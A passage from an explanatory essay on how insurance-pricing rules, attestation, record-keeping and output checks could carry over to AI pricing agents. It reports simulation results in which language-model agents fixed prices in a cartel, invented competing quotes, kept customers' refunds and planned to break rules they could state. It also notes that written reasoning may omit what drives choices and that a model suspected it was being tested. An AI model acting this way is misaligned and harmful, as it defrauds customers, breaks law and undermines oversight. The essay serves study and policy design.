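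Responsibility is clearer in insurance than it is for AI agents. In Britain a named senior manager must attest to compliance, and Colorado holds insurers responsible for models they buy. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, another may build the shopping software and a third may write the instructions. The company that deploys the agent is the natural one to hold responsible, since it chooses the goal and keeps the profit. But it may know little about how training affects the model's behavior, and the model's developer may not know what the agent is selling.

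The form of a rule also affects how reliably an AI system follows it. A programmer can write the British renewal limit as a formula, and barring errors like Direct Line's, the software can't exceed it. An instruction such as "do not fix prices" has no such guarantee, because an agent can describe a cartel as market stabilization. But instructions in words can cover situations nobody foresaw, and no programmer could list every form of collusion that Opus 5.5 turned down. A company can use both, giving the agent instructions about its conduct and having separate software check every price before it takes effect.

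### Evasion with and without intent

The software in the automatic renewal example can't decide to get around a rule, as an insurer's managers can, but it arrives at the same prices because those prices earned more. This part of the insurance record carries over best to AI, and anyone looking for a guilty motive would miss it.

The language-model agents mostly took forbidden or dishonest actions, sometimes after noting that an action was illegal, rather than finding a proxy for forbidden information. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models will misbehave if their training rewards it but find ways to rationalize this to themselves. That is a strong claim about what goes on inside a model, and the written records support a narrower one, that a model can correctly describe a rule and then plan to break it.

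Those records could make some cases easier to prove than the one against Allstate, where evidence about price elasticity emerged only after years of legal proceedings. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. An investigator with the same logs could apply the same test. But a model's written reasoning may omit some of what influences its choices, and a company that expected a lawsuit might not keep the logs. An output rule avoids both problems because it depends only on what customers paid.

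### Insurance remedies applied to AI

If a regulator collected pricing data, as the British regulator does, a company would have to record every quote, including the ones customers declined, along with the time, the version of the system and the data it had about the customer. For an agent with wider powers, the company would also have to record refunds, fees and messages to competitors. A supermarket app could probably produce most of this data already. Storing it without creating another large collection of personal data would be harder.

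Attestation would require a named manager who can switch the system off and has test results to rely on. An annual statement like Britain's would be too infrequent for agents that change every few months, so the manager should have to attest again whenever the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

Testing an agent is cheap compared with testing an insurer's pricing department. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104, so for around $10,400 a company could run 50 years with a rule and 50 without it to see whether the agent obeys the rule and what it does instead. Fable 5.2's suspicions are a reason not to rely on such tests alone.

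Output rules are probably the easiest to apply to AI systems. To follow the British rule, a company would have its system quote the same person twice, once as an existing customer and once as a new one, and charge the lower price. It would have to use the same version of the system for both quotes and remove any randomness, or the quotes could differ by chance. A rule for shops could be simpler, such as one price for everyone buying the same product at the same time.

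Comparing selected prices with indicated ones requires a separate estimate of cost. The travel insurance system has one because it starts from expected claims and chooses only the margin, so a regulator could see how much of each premium reflects cost and how much the software added. If the system set a final price directly from a customer's data, the company would have to build a cost model just for the comparison. Shops know what they pay for their goods, but the comparison would have less legal force for them because no general rule requires a shop's prices to follow its costs. It would still show when two customers who cost the same to serve pay different prices.

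Testing for proxies would still require data on the protected characteristic. If the system keeps learning, there is also the risk that a test result from March may not describe the prices it sets in June.

### The case for relying on existing law

Much of what the agents did in the simulations would already be illegal, or grounds for a lawsuit, if a company did it. Competitors who agree on a minimum price of $2.15 form a cartel whether people or software write the emails. Inventing a competing quote to get a discount can be fraud, and keeping a refund owed to a customer can break consumer law. Regulators have applied general laws to insurers' pricing in the American bans on price optimization and the Australian case against IAG's subsidiaries.

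On this view, a special law for AI would add little and could do harm. Lawmakers would have to define the technology, and companies would argue over the definition, as they did over price optimization. A general ban on deception or price-fixing doesn't need such a definition, so it still applies when AI agents start doing something new.

The argument is persuasive for cartels and lies but weaker for two other practices. In most places a shop can legally charge one customer more because software predicts that the customer will pay it, as long as the shop doesn't deceive anyone or discriminate against a protected group. Agents that keep prices high by monitoring one another's prices, as in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, may also be legal if they never agree to do so. Better enforcement wouldn't help where these practices are legal.

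Violations are hard to detect even when the law is clear, because shops don't file their prices with the state as insurers do. Requiring companies to keep pricing records would help enforce existing laws, and lawmakers could do this before deciding which new practices to ban.
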